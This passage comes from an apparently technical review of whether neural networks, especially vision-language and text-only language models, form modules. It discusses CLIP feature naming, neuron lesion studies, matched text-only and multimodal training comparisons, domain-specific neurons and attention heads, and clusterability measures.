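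All these results come from models that have separate image and text encoders and are trained to align their outputs. The results are useful for judging the tool, but they cannot show whether one network would develop image and text modules by itself.

### Naming visual features with words

Alignment between modalities can make a network easier to interpret even if the network has no modules. If an image feature and a word have similar directions, the word can label the feature, so researchers do not have to inspect thousands of pictures to guess what the feature represents.

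Kaushik and colleagues tested this on a simple classifier that used CLIP's vectors to detect blonde hair in photographs of celebrities. They named each dictionary feature after the closest phrase in a large vocabulary and identified the features that contributed most to the answer "blonde". With their shared dictionary, the top names included "blond girl", "blonde woman" and "britney spears", which suggests that the classifier relied partly on gender. With an ordinary dictionary, the top names included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". The researchers attribute these odd names to the lack of shared features, since an image-only feature may have no suitable phrase close to it.

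Other methods use the same principle in different ways. SpLiCE, as *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes it, explains a picture's CLIP vector a as a combination of a few words by finding the coefficients c that minimise

‖a − Dc‖² + λ‖c‖₁

The columns of D are CLIP's vectors for a fixed list of words, and the second term keeps the number of words small. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) instead trains the model itself to produce sparse features and names each one after the words that activate it most. Its "dog" feature responds to photographs, abstract logos and written text. The TEXTSPAN method (2024) labels attention heads in CLIP's image network by choosing descriptions whose vectors account for most of the variation in a head's output.

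These labels can mislead because a search for the closest word always returns one, even if none fits, and a fixed vocabulary cannot name a visual pattern it has no word for. A word also explains less of an image feature when their directions differ. If their similarity were 0.58, as in the baseball example, the word alone could account for only about a third of the feature's squared length.

A label based on the strongest response may also miss what a feature usually does. Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responded most strongly to the word "Ghana", and to flags and country names in general. They labelled more than 400 images across its whole range and found that medium activations, which are much more common, were mostly related to people's ethnicity. Someone who had named the neuron after its top words would have missed a possible source of bias. *Sparse CLIP* gives a milder example,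 a "British" feature whose top words are mostly city names, while its pictures show currency, buildings and food.

A label also does not show that the model uses the feature. One way to test this is to change the feature and see whether the effect matches the label. Lee and colleagues chose the text feature most associated with an object, such as one of the 80 kinds in a standard photo set, and added the direction of the matching image feature to pictures without that object. They then searched for the most similar pictures. The search returned pictures containing the object more reliably with their matched dictionaries than with the other methods. They had used words to find a useful visual feature, even though the image and text directions differed.

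This approach works best for models like CLIP, whose training aligns images with text. The logit lens does something similar for models that only generate text, but in LLaVA it gave the right word for only about a fifth of the plain-coloured patches.

### Could a concept unit be a module?

A neuron that responds to Spider-Man in any form could be a module defined by its function rather than its type of input. It has an identifiable role, and the definition doesn't require a module to handle only one modality. Such a unit could be more useful for Ngo's module pruning than an image module, because if a model had one unit for a dangerous concept, developers could remove that concept for both images and text by removing the unit.

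A module should also depend little on other parts, which is a harder requirement to meet. CLIP's neurons often work in combination. In Goh and colleagues' analysis, the model represents "jealous" mainly with neurons for success and grumpiness, and "bored" with neurons for relaxation and grumpiness, so disabling the grumpiness neuron should affect how it represents both emotions. A neuron near the output also relies on many earlier ones to recognise a costume, a drawing or a word, so it may be only the last step of a much larger mechanism.

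In one causal check, the researchers showed CLIP a blank image, raised the activity of the top neuron for each emotion they had analysed, and found that the score for the corresponding word increased. This shows that the neuron can influence the output, but CLIP may not depend on it. A stronger test would disable the Spider-Man neuron and check whether CLIP stops recognising him in photographs, drawings and writing but still recognises other characters, then repeat this with another character's neuron. A double dissociation in all three formats would be good evidence for modules organised by concept.

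A semantic hub raises the same question on a larger scale. Disabling the hub should harm work on pictures, sounds and text alike, so researchers would have to compare the effect on tasks that require meaning, such as judging whether an animal is a mammal, with the effect on tasks that do not, such as judging which of two sounds is louder. Wu and colleagues changed the information in the shared space but did not disable the space, so their experiments do not show whether the hub is a separate part of the network or a format that many parts use.

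## Models trained with and without images, compared

Most of the large models in which researchers have found divisions between images and text had already been trained on both, so those findings can't show that images caused the divisions. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that specialise in particular concepts in both text-only and multimodal models. They could suppress or strengthen a concept by editing as few as 1% of the heads. Because text-only models also have such heads, finding them in a multimodal model isn't evidence that images produced them.

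### What has to match

A causal test needs two models that differ only in whether they were trained on a second modality. They should train on the same text, because captions given to only one model could explain a difference between them. They should have the same number of parameters, since Béna and Goodman found that specialisation depends on how many neurons are available. They should use the same amount of computation, because longer training alone could strengthen or weaken specialisation. They should also learn the same number of tasks. Images usually add tasks, such as captioning and reading signs, and the network that Dobs and colleagues trained on faces and objects learned to process them separately without a second modality.

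If developers add images to the same text, the multimodal model trains for longer than the text-only model. If they replace some of the text with images, it trains on less text. A single comparison model therefore can't match it on both training length and amount of text.

Publicly released pairs of models are less closely matched. Qwen2.5-VL started from a text model but then had much more training, so a difference between the two could come from the images, the new text or the extra training itself.

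### The BabyLM models

The closest match is an early study of small models, *Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Language Models Are Highly Modular* (Klerings, Bartelt and Mueller, 2024). The researchers used data from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about as much language as a child receives. Of the roughly 100 million words, half were text without pictures, mostly transcribed speech and language addressed to children, and half were captions with their images. The text-only models were trained on the same captions without the images. Both kinds of model had the same architecture, GIT, and the researchers trained each configuration three times from different random weights.

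The two kinds of model were not perfectly matched. The multimodal models received images through DINOv2, an encoder already trained on pictures, so part of their modularity was built in. Training also stopped early if a model began to overfit, so the two kinds may have trained for different lengths of time.

Training with images made no significant difference to scores on written tests. When captions and other text had equal weight in training, the multimodal models chose the grammatical sentence in 70.0% of pairs and the text-only models in 72.0%. On a test of world knowledge, both kinds of model scored 51.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

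These matched models could have shown whether training on images makes a network more modular, but Klerings and colleagues compared only the models' test scores. They looked for modules in the best multimodal model, which they ran with and without images. This shows how an image in the input affects a trained model, but not how training on images affected it.

They used attribution patching, which estimates each neuron's effect from gradients, to find the neurons that matter for each task, as Nikankin and colleagues did to find circuits. They divided each benchmark into subtasks and, for each subtask, listed the 100 feed-forward neurons in the text layers with the largest effects. They call the model highly modular because the lists for tasks from different benchmarks mostly contained different neurons, while the lists for similar tasks overlapped more. Many pairs of question types in VQA,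 a set of questions about photographs, shared over 70 of their 100 neurons.

Adding pictures increased the overlap between the neurons for different benchmarks. Pairs of subtasks, one from MMStar and one from Winoground, two other tests of image understanding, shared at most 30% of their neurons without pictures, but some shared 40% to 60% when pictures were included. Within a single benchmark, the overlap rose for some pairs of subtasks and fell for others. In both benchmarks, the neurons for a subtask with its picture hardly overlapped with those for the same subtask without it.

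That last result is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because GIT could barely do these tasks. On Winoground, it scored 57.0% with pictures and 50.0%, or chance level, without them. On MMStar, it scored 26.7% with pictures and 22.6% without. VQA is a better test, since GIT chose the right answer from eight options 52.6% of the time with the picture and 48.6% without it. GIT also used largely different neurons in the two conditions on VQA. But a second model, Flamingo, used many of the same neurons in both. Its developers had trained its image and text parts separately and then frozen them, so the result may depend on how a model learns to combine its inputs.

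The researchers also lesioned the neurons for VQA by setting them to their average activation. Accuracy fell on eight of the ten question types. In some cases, even with the picture present, lesioning the neurons listed for the text-only version reduced accuracy as much as lesioning those listed for the version with pictures. The two lists may be redundant, or the model may share more neurons between the conditions than a list of 100 can show.

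The greater overlap between benchmarks could even be a sign of an image module. If every picture task uses the same neurons to process the image, those neurons will appear on every task's list. Researchers could test this by disabling the neurons that all the picture tasks share and checking whether the model can still judge grammar.

No direct replication seems to have appeared since. Klerings and colleagues released both the models trained with images and their text-only counterparts, so other researchers could run the neuron analysis on the text-only models without training new ones.

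### Images that change how a model reads text

A later paper, *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026), did compare mechanisms before and after training on images. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on a retrieval task. The model read a list of coloured shapes and a list that assigned an item to each shape, then had to name the item that belonged to a given colour. It first learned the task from text with up to eight shapes. The researchers then trained it on the same task with pictures of the shapes, using a frozen image encoder, and finally on a mixture of 80% text and 20% images.

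The researchers tested the models on written lists of more than eight shapes. Training on images also gives a model practice with longer inputs, because a picture takes up many tokens. To control for this, they trained some models with meaningless filler tokens between the shapes.

| Training | Accuracy on longer written lists |
|---|---|
| Text | 37.2% |
| Text with filler | 57.5% |
| Text, then images | 69.5% |
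| Text, then images, with filler | 83.6% |

Filler alone produced 20.3 of the 32.3 points that the model gained from images, so a model can get much of the apparent benefit of images without them. Images still added 26.1 points when both models had trained with filler.

Buzeta and colleagues used activation patching to find out how the models linked colours to shapes. In its last layer, the text-only model relied almost entirely on position, such as whether a shape came third. After training on images, the model mostly matched the content of the tokens instead, and it kept doing this when it returned to text. Position is unreliable in images because they have no fixed reading order.

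Training on a second modality can therefore change how a model processes the first, but this doesn't show that the model's parts became more independent. Matching by content works for both lists and pictures, so training on images might have led the model to use the same method for both.

Other researchers compare individual features before and after a language model is trained to accept images. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find features that respond more to image tokens and whose directions changed substantially during multimodal training. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a similar method to study how features come to represent spatial relations. Any further training can change some features, so researchers would also need a copy of the original model with an equal amount of further training on text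 to attribute such changes to images.

### A direction between text and images

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for traces of image training in text-only tasks. They tested ten multimodal configurations on two kinds of task. Spatial-imagery tasks, such as deciding whether a list of movements leads back to the start, invite the reader to picture a scene. Symbol tasks, such as working out whether a logical expression is true, require only formal rules.

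For each model, they computed the direction that separates its average text vector from its average image vector:

v = (μ_text − μ_visual) / ‖μ_text − μ_visual‖

They then removed some or all of this direction from each token's vector h while the model read a written question:

h ← h − α(h·v)v

With α = 1, nothing remains along v. With α = 0.5, half remains.

The table shows where the removal acted and how selective it was. Selectivity is the change in accuracy on the symbol task minus the change on the spatial task, in percentage points. Layers are numbered from 0.

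| Model | Source of the direction | Layers | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Text and image entries in the token table | 5 | 33.2 |
| Emu3 | Activations at each layer | 0–7 | 20.8 |
| Liquid | Activations at each layer | 27 | 21.6 |
| BAGEL | Activations in the image-generation path | 21–27 | 16.8 |
| Janus-Pro | Activations in the image-generation path | 22–28 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Activations at each layer | 0–8 | 30.0 |
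| Chameleon-30B | Activations at each layer, with real images | 12–23 | 33.2 |

The remaining three configurations are other sizes of Qwen3-VL, where removing the direction acted between layers 3 and 18. In Chameleon-7B, removing it lowered accuracy on the movement task by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. Random directions did not reproduce the effect in any of the nine configurations where the original method worked. Zhang and colleagues argue that the direction acts where each architecture combines vision and language. This happens early in Chameleon-7B and Qwen3-VL, but late in Liquid, whose developers added images to a finished text model.

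Chameleon-30B was the exception. Removing a direction computed from its token table had no selective effect, and neither did six other attempts. The researchers then passed real images through the whole model and recomputed the direction from its activations. Removing this new direction lowered accuracy on the movement task from 57.6% to 24.0% and barely changed accuracy on logical expressions. The original failure seems to have come from a poor estimate of the direction. But Janus-Pro also needed a third attempt, and adjusting a method until it works makes a chance positive result more likely.

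The paper calls its results double dissociations, but it reports no second lesion that harms the symbol tasks and spares the spatial ones. The removal also sometimes harmed the symbol tasks. In BAGEL, it lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, by 53.6 points.

The movement task is also a poor measure of reasoning in Chameleon-7B. The questions have yes-or-no answers, and the model answered 42.0% correctly before the lesion and 14.4% after it. Guessing would score higher than either, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely more on other tests. In the best of these, Qwen3-VL-8B had to work out what a described scene would look like from another position. The lesion lowered its accuracy from 59.3% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, although the model still gave complete answers.

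The direction is not always specific to spatial information. In Qwen3-VL-32B, removing it lowered accuracy at recalling the colours and materials of described objects from 100% to 29%, though the questions involved no spatial relations. In the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on this test fell by only 4 points.

### What happened in the text-only counterparts

Zhang and colleagues also removed the directions from text-only models. Removing the direction found in Chameleon-7B had almost no effect on LLaMA-7B, where accuracy on the movement task fell by 2.0 points. They conclude that multimodal training introduced the effect in Chameleon.

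This conclusion is too strong, because Chameleon did not start from LLaMA-7B and so does not share its internal directions. Two separately trained networks can store the same information along unrelated directions. Chameleon's direction would then be close to a random one in LLaMA-7B, even if LLaMA-7B had an equivalent direction elsewhere. The paper describes failed transfers between model families as uninformative.

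The Qwen models allow a better comparison because the multimodal versions started from text models and may have kept many of their directions. A direction from Qwen2.5-VL had a selective effect of 18.5 points in the text-only Qwen2.5-7B. A direction from Qwen3-VL-8B had an effect of about 34 points in Qwen3-8B, compared with 30.0 in Qwen3-VL-8B itself. The text model also lost about 5 points on every task, while the multimodal model's symbol task was unharmed. Training on images may have reduced these side effects, but it did not make the selective effect larger in this pair, and the text model already had a similar one. Qwen3's training data are not fully public, so Qwen2.5 is safer evidence that the effect does not require images.

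A fairer test would use the difference between the average activations on the movement task and on logical expressions, a direction the researchers also computed for Chameleon-30B. Computing it requires no images, so they could find the equivalent direction separately in each text-only and multimodal model and compare the effects of removing it.

A clear effect of image training would not show that a model has an image module. If the model uses representations shaped by images to solve written problems, its image and text processing depend on each other, which counts against separate modules for images and text.

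### A comparison that would decide the matter

A better experiment would train several models from scratch with the same architecture and no image encoder. All would train on the same basic text, and all but the first would also train on an equal amount of additional material.

| Added material | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Shows what the basic text produces |
| More text of the same kind | Measures the effect of longer training |
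| A second text domain | Measures the effect of more varied work |
| Images | Measures the effect of a second modality |

The second text domain is the most important control. If it makes a network as modular as images do, the cause is varied data rather than images in particular. The domain has to differ enough from the basic text and should support the same tasks as the images. One option is to convert each picture into a written list of objects, colours and coordinates. Both models could then learn to answer the same questions about a scene, such as which object is to the left of the red one.

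Researchers should choose one measure of modularity before training. Saha and colleagues' double dissociation index would work, with grammar judgements as one task and questions about scenes as the other. Researchers would also have to fix the layers, the size of the subspaces and how far the linear map may stretch them. Otherwise, they could keep trying different choices until one group of models looked more modular.

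The models must also be about equally accurate before the lesion, because the highest index a model can reach depends on that accuracy. Otherwise, the model trained on lists could look more modular just because lists are easier to read than pictures. Replacing the pictures with blank ones would show whether the image model uses them at all.

To test whether training with images also divides up the processing of text, researchers could compute the index for pairs of written tasks in all four kinds of model. They could have made this comparison with the BabyLM twins, but did not.

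Random starting weights affect the results enough that researchers would need to train more than one model of each kind. Suppose the index varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and training on images raises it by 0.05. Researchers would need about 17 models of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Training that many is practical only for small models. They could repeat the experiment at two or three sizes to see whether the difference grows or shrinks.

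## Modules organised by kind of task instead of kind of input

The network that Dobs and colleagues trained on faces and objects divided by task, although all its inputs were images. Predicting the next word of a text also involves many kinds of task, since one sentence may require grammar, another arithmetic, and a third an understanding of someone's feelings. Research on language models can show whether they also divide by task.

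Early evidence came from patterns of activity. Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, grouped the feed-forward neurons of trained text models into experts whose neurons tended to be active together. Different experts were active on different language tasks, but the pattern did not always follow the kind of task. The datasets QQP and MRPC both test whether two texts mean the same thing, and MNLI and RTE both test whether one statement follows from another. But one expert was very active on QQP and MNLI and hardly active on MRPC and RTE, so it was apparently responding to something else about the datasets.

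### Forty-six written tasks

Han, Andreas and colleagues also used interventions in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave 46 written tasks to six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks test language, for example choosing between "stand" and "stands". Twenty test formal reasoning, which includes arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of short programs. Nine test physical reasoning, such as judging whether an object floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as inferring how someone feels after winning a competition. Neuroscientists associate each of these four domains with a different network in the human brain.

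Each problem is paired with a slightly changed version that has a different correct answer, such as 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. The researchers used attribution patching to estimate how much each feed-forward neuron contributes to the right answer, measured at the last token before the answer. For each task, they listed the top 0.1% of neurons, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They computed the intersection over union for every pair of lists.

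The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two lists of 2,000 neurons would therefore share about 457 neurons within a domain and 117 across domains. Two random lists of that length from a model with two million neurons would share about two. Tasks from different domains thus share far more neurons than expected by chance, but even tasks from the same domain share less than a quarter of the neurons on their lists.

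To test whether the models depend on these neurons, Han and colleagues disabled the neurons listed for one task and measured accuracy on another. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when both tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain of the disabled neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
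|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Language was the most clearly separated domain. Disabling the language neurons hardly affected the other domains, and disabling the other domains' neurons lowered performance on the language tasks by only 0.4 points, so there is a double dissociation between language and reasoning. For social reasoning, the difference between the two kinds of loss was not statistically significant.

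The size of the losses depends on the type of lesion. Han and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the twin problem, which pushes the model towards the twin's answer. When they replaced activations with averages instead, in Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the loss within physical reasoning fell from 14.9 to 1.8. Lesions still did more harm within a domain than outside it, but the model kept most of its ability without these neurons.

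The division is also sharp only among the most important neurons. When the lists included the top 5% of neurons, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Longer lists overlap more by chance, but Han and colleagues also found that disabling the top 5% in Qwen2.5-32B had less selective effects than disabling fewer neurons. It lowered scores by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points outside it.

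### Controls for wording

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, and seven of the nine physical tasks share a template. The neurons might therefore group by wording instead of by the reasoning a task requires. As a first check, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 represents the meanings of many of the words but can't solve most of the problems. It answered both versions of a language problem correctly 77% of the time. In the other three domains, it did so only 3% to 9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it usually chose the same answer for both versions.

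GPT-2 should show the same four groups if wording were the whole explanation, but its groups were less distinct. Its overlap within domains was 2.67 times its overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the larger models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.57, so it had little separation among the three kinds of reasoning.

The standardised effect size was 0.37 in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in the large models, so Han and colleagues overstate the difference when they describe the effect in GPT-2 as an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model. GPT-2 is also 200 to 1,000 times smaller, so its weaker grouping could come from its size or its poorer handling of meaning, not just its failure to solve the problems. An early training checkpoint of one of the large models would be a closer comparison.

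For the second check, the researchers grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts and compared the groups with the four domains, using a score that is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. Groups based on shared vocabulary scored 0.12, and groups from SBERT, a model that represents the meanings of sentences, scored 0.39. Groups based on shared neurons scored 0.78. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted.

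These checks cover the prompts but not the answers. At the last token before the answer, a neuron can score highly because it makes a certain kind of word more likely. The answers to many formal tasks are numbers, while the answers to several social tasks are emotions, so some of the listed neurons may help to produce numbers without doing any arithmetic. Researchers could test this with arithmetic problems whose answers are "true" or "false". If disabling the usual arithmetic neurons also made the model worse at these problems, the neurons would be doing more than helping to produce numbers.

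### Had the six models trained on images?

These models are a good control for the claim about modalities only if they never trained on images. Han and colleagues do not say whether the models did, but other documents strongly indicate the answer for four of the six.

The largest of the six models that Han and colleagues studied, Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407, seems to have been a text model. Mistral AI's *Pixtral Large* (2024) describes a later model that adds an image encoder to Mistral Large 2, and the company's *Model Card for Pixtral-Large-Instruct-2411* identifies the base model as Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407. The smallest, Mistral Small 3, also seems to have been a text model, since Ollama, which distributes open models, describes Mistral Small 3.1 as adding vision to it. Two others belong to the Qwen2.5 series, whose developers added images separately to make Qwen2.5-VL. For Llama-3.1-70B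 and OLMo-2-32B, the only evidence that they are text models is that Han and colleagues present them as ordinary language models.

The uncertainty about those two matters little, because every model showed the pattern by itself. In Mistral-Large, overlap was 12.5% within domains and 2.9% across them. Lesions lowered performance by 23.1 points within domains and 2.7 points across them. One text-only model with this result is enough to show that a network can develop domain-specific neurons without images.

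Han and colleagues did not train a comparison model on more uniform text, so their evidence does not show that varied tasks caused the modules. Most of the evidence for modality as a cause has the same gap. Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that separate neurons protect a network from interference, which occurs when learning one task changes weights that another task depends on.

The result complicates the theories that rely on a penalty for neural activity. Han and colleagues point out that these models' training objective does not penalise having many active neurons, yet some specialisation between neurons appeared. The conflict is limited, because the neurons here specialise much less strictly than Dorrell and colleagues' definition of modularity requires.

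### Decodable and detachable skills

Networks don't develop separate neurons for every difference between texts. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, call a domain decodable if a simple probe can recognise it from the network's activity, and detachable if disabling a particular group of neurons harms performance on that domain but not on others. A domain can be decodable without being detachable, because the neurons that carry information about it may also be used for every other domain.

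The researchers compared a coarse division of text with a fine one in three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The coarse division was between English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. The fine division was between school and university subjects: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. For each neuron n and domain d, they calculated

share(d, n) = M(d, n) / Σ M(d′, n)

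where M is the neuron's average absolute activity on a domain and the sum covers all four domains. A neuron with an average of 0.8 on Chinese and 0.1 on each of the others has a Chinese share of 0.8/1.1, or 73%. A neuron with no preference has a share of 25% for every domain.

None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 60% for any subject, although a probe could identify the subject with more than 85% accuracy. For the coarse division, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons exceeded 60%. The researchers then disabled the 2% of neurons with the strongest preference for each language or for code, and subtracted the effect of disabling random neurons. Prediction error in the matching domain rose by 1.82 to 3.37 nats on average, while error in the other domains hardly changed. A rise of 3.37 nats means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about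 29.

Subjects were somewhat detachable, so the contrast is less absolute than the title suggests. Disabling a subject's neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by 0.121 to 0.181 on average, compared with 0.031 to 0.076 on the others, although Armstrong and colleagues call the lesion results flat. They also disabled only individual neurons. Saha and colleagues found separations that appear only after a rotation, so the subjects might be easier to detach along other directions in the activity.

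Armstrong and colleagues conclude that detachable groups form "where and only where training data was modular at the token level". Chinese and English text contain mostly different tokens, so training on one would not change many of the neurons used for the other. A biology question and a physics question share most of their words, so training on either would change many of the same weights. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from existing models without varying the training data.

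The results of Han and colleagues also suggest that the rule is too strict. Their physical and social tasks are both in ordinary English, yet disabling neurons for one physical task harmed other physical tasks about four times as much as tasks in other domains. Part of the disagreement may come from the methods, since Armstrong and colleagues selected neurons by how active they were, while Han and colleagues selected them by their estimated effect on the answer. It may also arise because subjects are not the same as kinds of reasoning. Questions about history and biology may both require a model to recall a fact, so processing them separately would have little benefit.

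Even the coarse division depends on more than the form of the text. Disabling the code neurons lowered accuracy on GSM8K, whose mathematics problems are in English, by 16 to 24 points more than disabling random neurons did. Disabling the English neurons had a smaller effect in all three models. The code neurons may support step-by-step calculation, or they may respond to the numbers and symbols that appear in both code and mathematics. Either way, removing them to stop a model from writing code would also make it worse at mathematics.

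### Are images more like a language or a subject?

Armstrong and colleagues call their coarse division one of "language and modality", but it includes no images or sound. By their rule, images should behave more like languages than like subjects. Image patches and words enter a model as very different vectors, so training on images should produce neurons that researchers can detach. Divisions within a modality, such as between photographs of animals and those of buildings, should behave like subjects.

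The experiments on experts do not fit this prediction well, since removing Qwen3-VL's vision-exclusive experts hardly affected its answers about pictures. This is possibly because a model has to write Chinese as well as read it, while most vision-language models receive images but produce only text. In the three models that Armstrong and colleagues studied, the Spanish and Chinese neurons were mostly in the final layers, where a model chooses its next word. Much of their role may be to produce words in those languages, and image neurons can't have an equivalent role in a model that never produces images.

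Repeating the test on a model that generates both images and text would show whether this matters. Researchers would disable the neurons most selective for images, then measure how well the model predicts images, answers questions about them and predicts text. If only image prediction got worse, those neurons would form an output module, and studying them would reveal little about how the model interprets images.

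### Attention heads with particular functions

Attention heads could also be divided by task. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, looked for such a division in six models. They used GPT-4.1 to break 1,409 questions about pictures into 5,744 simpler steps, and annotators checked that each step was labelled with the right one of eight functions. Three functions are mainly visual: recognising basic features such as colour, recognising objects and scenes, and recalling visual knowledge. The other five are understanding text, recalling facts, mathematics, inference and decision-making.

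The researchers trained a probe for each head and function to tell whether the model was performing that function or another. They assigned to each function the 10% of heads with the most accurate probes. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this identifies heads from which a function is decodable. The method is imprecise because each probe also received the average output of all the heads in the same layer, so a head could score well because of the other heads.

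Jiang and colleagues then reduced the output of the selected heads almost to zero and compared the effect with that of doing the same to random heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy on inference was 1.3% when they suppressed the inference heads and 85.3% when they suppressed random heads. However, about a quarter of the 48 comparisons across models and functions did not reach the usual 5% level of statistical significance.

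A score near zero may also mean that the model has stopped working properly. In one case, a model whose heads for understanding text had been disabled answered a question with "Your answer here", apparently a placeholder from its instructions. Jiang and colleagues partly address this by disabling the heads for one function and testing the model on another. This did less harm than disabling the heads for the function being tested.

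The heads mattered less on questions from other datasets. On OK-VQA, a test that combines pictures with general knowledge, disabling the heads for recognising objects and scenes changed accuracy by three points or less in five of the six models, but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's from 54% to 7%. On arithmetic with pictures, disabling the mathematics heads lowered accuracy from 94% to 0% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 93% to 13% in InternVL3-8B, and by 11 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The other three models already scored 20% or below and did not clearly get worse.

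Some heads seem to serve several functions, since 18% of the selected heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B belonged to more than one. Heads for visual functions attended mostly to image tokens, heads for language functions attended mostly to text, and some attended to both. But these results do not show whether functions cut across modalities, because the labels combine function with modality. "Visual knowledge recall" and "language knowledge recall" might have different heads because recalling facts works differently for pictures, or because one set of questions relies more on the image. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the heads for mathematics with pictures are also necessary for written mathematics.

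*Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping group of researchers, found similar heads in language models working only with text. It assigned heads to eight functions, including retrieving information from the prompt and recalling facts from training. The table shows how many answers stayed close to the model's original ones after different lesions.

| Model | Heads disabled | Retrieval answers preserved | Recall answers preserved |
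|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Retrieval | 8.2% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recall | 75.3% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38.2% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 71.2% | 30.3% |

Qwen3-8B shows a double dissociation, and Saha and colleagues' index is about 0.19 with random lesions as the baseline. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the retrieval heads harmed recall more than disabling the recall heads did, so the index is zero. COMET, a second measure of how much the answers changed, did show a dissociation in Llama, so the result depends on the measure.

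### What images could still add

A network trained only on text can develop parts that specialise in particular kinds of reasoning or particular languages, so task specialisation does not require multimodal input.

Images could still add a division of their own or strengthen the existing ones. Nikankin and colleagues presented five tasks as both images and text, and researchers could use these to compare the influence of task and modality within one model. They could measure how many of the neurons used for counting in pictures are also used for counting in text, and how many are also used for arithmetic in pictures. The model would be organised mainly by task if the first overlap were larger, while modality would matter more if the second were.

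Whether modules divide by task or by modality may depend on where researchers look. Just before the answer, the model needs the same number words for both versions of a counting task, which favours a division by task. At the picture, it has to interpret an image for both counting and arithmetic, which favours a division by modality. Researchers would therefore have to compare the two kinds of division separately at the data, the question and the answer.

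## Whether modules make a network easier to understand

Finding a module helps interpretability only if it saves researchers work. Suppose a layer has 64 neurons, each either on or off, so that it has up to 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) patterns of activity. If the layer consists of four independent modules of 16 neurons, each module has at most 65,536 patterns, so someone who studies them one at a time has at most 262,144 patterns to consider. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar count to argue that modular networks are simpler. But the modules' patterns can occur in any combination, so the whole layer still has up to 2⁶⁴ patterns, and researchers save work only if they can ignore the other modules while studying one.

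For modules to make a large model easier to understand, four premises have to hold:

1. Researchers can find the modules reliably.
2. Each module does a job that people can describe.
3. The modules interact little enough for researchers to study them separately.
4. The boundaries between modules match what researchers want to know.

The experiments described so far partly support each premise. Whether researchers find modules depends on the test, since Saha and colleagues found some only after rotating a network's activity. Some groups of neurons have jobs that people can describe, such as processing grammar, but no one has found a job for which Qwen3-VL needs its vision-exclusive experts. The groups also vary in how independent they are. Armstrong and colleagues found that disabling the Chinese neurons in a Mistral model raised its prediction error by 8.58 nats on Chinese and by only 0.013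 on English, but disabling its code neurons also made it worse at mathematics. The boundaries of the groups found so far follow languages, kinds of reasoning or kinds of input, and none of the groups corresponds to deception.

A more direct test is to make a network modular on purpose and see whether it becomes easier to understand.

### A penalty on connections between modules

Golechha and colleagues divide the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix into k modules and measure how much of the connection strength stays inside them:

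C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² within modules) / (sum of all Wᵢⱼ²)

The measure C is called clusterability. It is 1 if no connections run between modules, and about 1/k if the weights are random and the k modules are equal in size. Because the measure squares the weights, one connection of strength 2 counts as much as four of strength 1.

By this measure, ordinary trained networks are highly entangled. A small network that classified photographs from CIFAR-10 scored about 0.6 with two modules, compared with 0.5 for random weights. The table shows results for Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model, before and after the researchers trained it to be modular.

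| Number of modules | Random weights | Before modular training | After modular training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

Filan and colleagues found that trained networks are often more clusterable than shuffled copies, which seems to conflict with this result. But even in their networks, most of the connection strength was between clusters rather than within them. Both results suggest that any natural clusters in the weights are far too weak for researchers to treat as separate.

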